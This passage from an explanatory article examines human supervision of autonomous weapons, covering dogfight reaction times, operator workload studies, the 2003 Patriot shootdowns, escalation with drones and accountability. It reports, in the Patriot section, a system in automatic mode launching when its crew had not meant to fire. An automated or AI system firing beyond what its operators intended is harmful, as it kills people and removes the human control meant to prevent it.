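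| Armed vessel and unknown craft | Whether the craft is hostile | In the last three minutes | Video, radar and the craft's response to warnings |

### About a second to react

Supervising an aircraft in a close fight is harder still. In their head-on passes, the X-62A and the crewed F-16 closed at 1,760 feet a second, so a person had about 1.1 seconds to react when the aircraft were 2,000 feet apart.

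US Federal Aviation Administration guidance allows a pilot 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft, recognise the danger, decide on a turn and get the aircraft to respond. In that time the two jets would close 22,000 feet, so a safety pilot who waited until they were 2,000 feet apart would act far too late. An alert test pilot with a finger on the switch reacts faster, but would still use part of the remaining second or so to notice the problem. Supervision at these speeds therefore has to rely mostly on limits that people set before the fight and a monitor that enforces them.

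DARPA's ACE programme, which flew the X-62A's dogfighting agents, also studied how much pilots trust such software. In 2021 DARPA described tests in L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa. A safety pilot in the front seat carried out the AI's commands by hand, so that the AI seemed to the pilot in the back to be flying. While the pilot in the back worked on a separate battle-management task, sensors recorded that pilot's physical responses and gaze direction. The gaze data showed how often the pilot looked up to check on the aircraft.

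Gaze data measures pilots' behaviour, which is more useful than asking them whether they trust the AI. But a pilot who rarely looks up may be trusting an unreliable controller. The right amount of checking depends on how often the controller fails, which gaze data doesn't measure. DARPA's announcement gave no results.

### One operator, many vehicles

Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel manage 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles at once, redirecting them in flight. Performance and situational awareness fell significantly with 16 missiles. The study suggests that people do markedly worse once they are busy more than about 70% of the time. If each drone boat needs one minute of attention an hour, that limit allows 42 boats per operator, well short of the hundred reported for Saronic's boats.

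With 20 such boats, the operator is busy a third of the time on average, so if requests arrive at random, about a third of them will have to wait. A minute's wait hardly matters on a patrol, but it is serious if the request concerns a boat that will arrive in three minutes.

One person can supervise more machines when the machines need less help. In field exercises for a DARPA swarm programme, Julie Adams and colleagues (2023) found that one commander could supervise more than 100 air and ground robots. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time. The study shows that one person can direct a large swarm's movements, but the robots were not firing real weapons, so it doesn't show that a commander could properly consider a hundred decisions to kill.

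### The Patriot shootdowns

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. The Tornado's identification signal wasn't working, and the British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The Patriot crew approved the shot, but they had only the system's incorrect information to base their decision on.

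Shortly afterwards, a Patriot radar targeted an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the crew had ordered the launchers to "ready" without meaning to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched.

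A Defense Science Board task force concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had been trained to trust the software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks. But the Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles in the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or roughly 4,600 for each missile. With so many friendly flights, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill someone. The two shootdowns amount to one in about 20,000 sorties, a rate so low that a few hundred error-free tests would provide almost no information about it.

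The task force recommended involving operators more. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, warned that people are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right, and that a short course doesn't prepare them to overrule it. A crew in the loop needs independent information, practice with cases where the machine is wrong, and permission to hold fire.

Human judgment can also make things worse. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, reported that it was descending towards the ship.

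### What a slow check costs

A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres a second reaches a ship 83 seconds after it appears over the horizon 25 kilometres away. If 20 arrive together, the crew can't consider each one, and insisting on it might sink the ship. The argument for letting the machine fire is very strong here, and Directive 3000.09 already exempts supervised defences against such attacks from the senior review.

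Whether a human check does more good than harm depends on how many friendly aircraft and how many attackers are in the sky. Suppose an air-defence battery would wrongly fire on one in 500 friendly aircraft, and a human check prevents nine in ten of those mistakes but lets one in 20 attackers through because of the delay. On a day with 1,000 friendly aircraft and 10 attackers, the check saves an average of 1.8 friendly aircraft and lets 0.5 attackers through. On a day with 10 friendly aircraft and 100 attackers, it saves an average of about 0.02 friendly aircraft and lets five attackers through. In 2003 the Patriot batteries were operating among many friendly aircraft and few attackers, but with procedures designed for a heavy attack with few friendly aircraft around.

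The argument for speed is much weaker for most attacks. The Corsairs at Bandar Abbas struck a building, which couldn't move, so a few minutes' checking before they set out would not have harmed the mission. An air battle falls between the two cases. If a CCA has to wait 10 seconds for approval and the enemy's drones don't, an enemy jet flying at 250 metres a second gets 2.5 kilometres closer in that time, which might decide who fires first. Commanders can recover some of that time by approving specific targets before they come into range.

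A human check adds delay and very little safety if the person only confirms what a display shows, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado.

### When nobody is aboard

A government may be more willing to send a vehicle into a dangerous place if it has no crew, and an opponent may be more willing to shoot it down. Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this in wargames with military officers, in which some lost a crewed aircraft and others lost a drone. The players who lost a drone retaliated less. They were also more willing to send drones on risky missions in the first place, so the number of incidents could rise even if each one is less dangerous.

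By contrast, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report by Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems contributed to escalation that the players hadn't intended. RAND's analysts also thought that machines might be worse than people at recognising a signal to back down. The two findings are compatible, because Lin-Greenberg studied how people respond to a loss, while RAND studied forces in which machines also respond. However, players in any wargame know that nobody will die, and RAND's conclusion is based on very little play.

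Most real incidents have ended without escalation. China seized an American underwater glider in the South China Sea in December 2016 and returned it five days later. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the operators brought the drone down in the water. The United States protested and resumed its flights.

The exception was in June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone and the incident came close to causing a larger conflict. President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike ten minutes before it was due because it might kill 150 people, which would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. This supports the idea that countries show more restraint when no crew is lost, but the strike had been minutes away. None of these vehicles fired a weapon by itself, so we can't tell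 from the record what would happen if one killed somebody by mistake.

Agreements meant to prevent such incidents were written for crewed ships and aircraft. The 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which still applies to Russia, defines a warship as having a crew under naval discipline and an aircraft as "manned". These definitions exclude drones, though an uncrewed vessel might count as a naval auxiliary. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which Pacific navies adopted in 2014, is voluntary and relies heavily on radio calls between ships. An uncrewed vessel can follow it only if its software or a remote operator can interpret a radio call and reply. The collision rules apply to uncrewed warships, but they don't cover harassment, seizure or pointing a weapon.

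### Responsibility for a wrongful strike

A state is responsible for unlawful attacks by its armed forces whether a person or a program chose the target. It can owe compensation even if nobody committed a crime. After the Vincennes shootdown, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting liability.

Individual guilt is much harder to establish. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, or in some cases recklessness, so an operator who reasonably relied on a display that turned out to be wrong has probably not committed one. Commanders can be guilty if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent them. But a machine can't commit a crime, so prosecutors would have to show that the commander's own decision was criminal, for example because the commander sent the weapon into a ferry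 route despite tests showing that it couldn't tell ferries from warships.

Victims would also struggle to sue the manufacturer in an American court. US law broadly protects the government and its contractors from lawsuits over combat activities and over designs the government approved.

Critics call the result an accountability gap. The US memorandum NSPM-11 states that commanders remain accountable at every level, and the UN holds that responsibility can't pass to a machine. Neither statement settles how to divide the blame when several people each made a reasonable choice. If a CCA shot down an airliner, one company might have built the sensor and another the mission software, an officer might have set the identification threshold, and a pilot might have approved the track. In the example of the scattered tank formation, Just Security finds it unclear whether the commander who approved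 the original target would be responsible for what the swarm hit later.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. The program that produced the wrong track would then undergo the same tests and reviews as the drone that fired. The proposal would also cover a lot of software that only advises people, which could slow that software's use considerably.

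Investigators would need to know which software version was running, what the sensors recorded, what the operator saw and how long the operator had to decide. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a Government Accountability Office survey of officials on ten military AI projects, including target recognition. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use.
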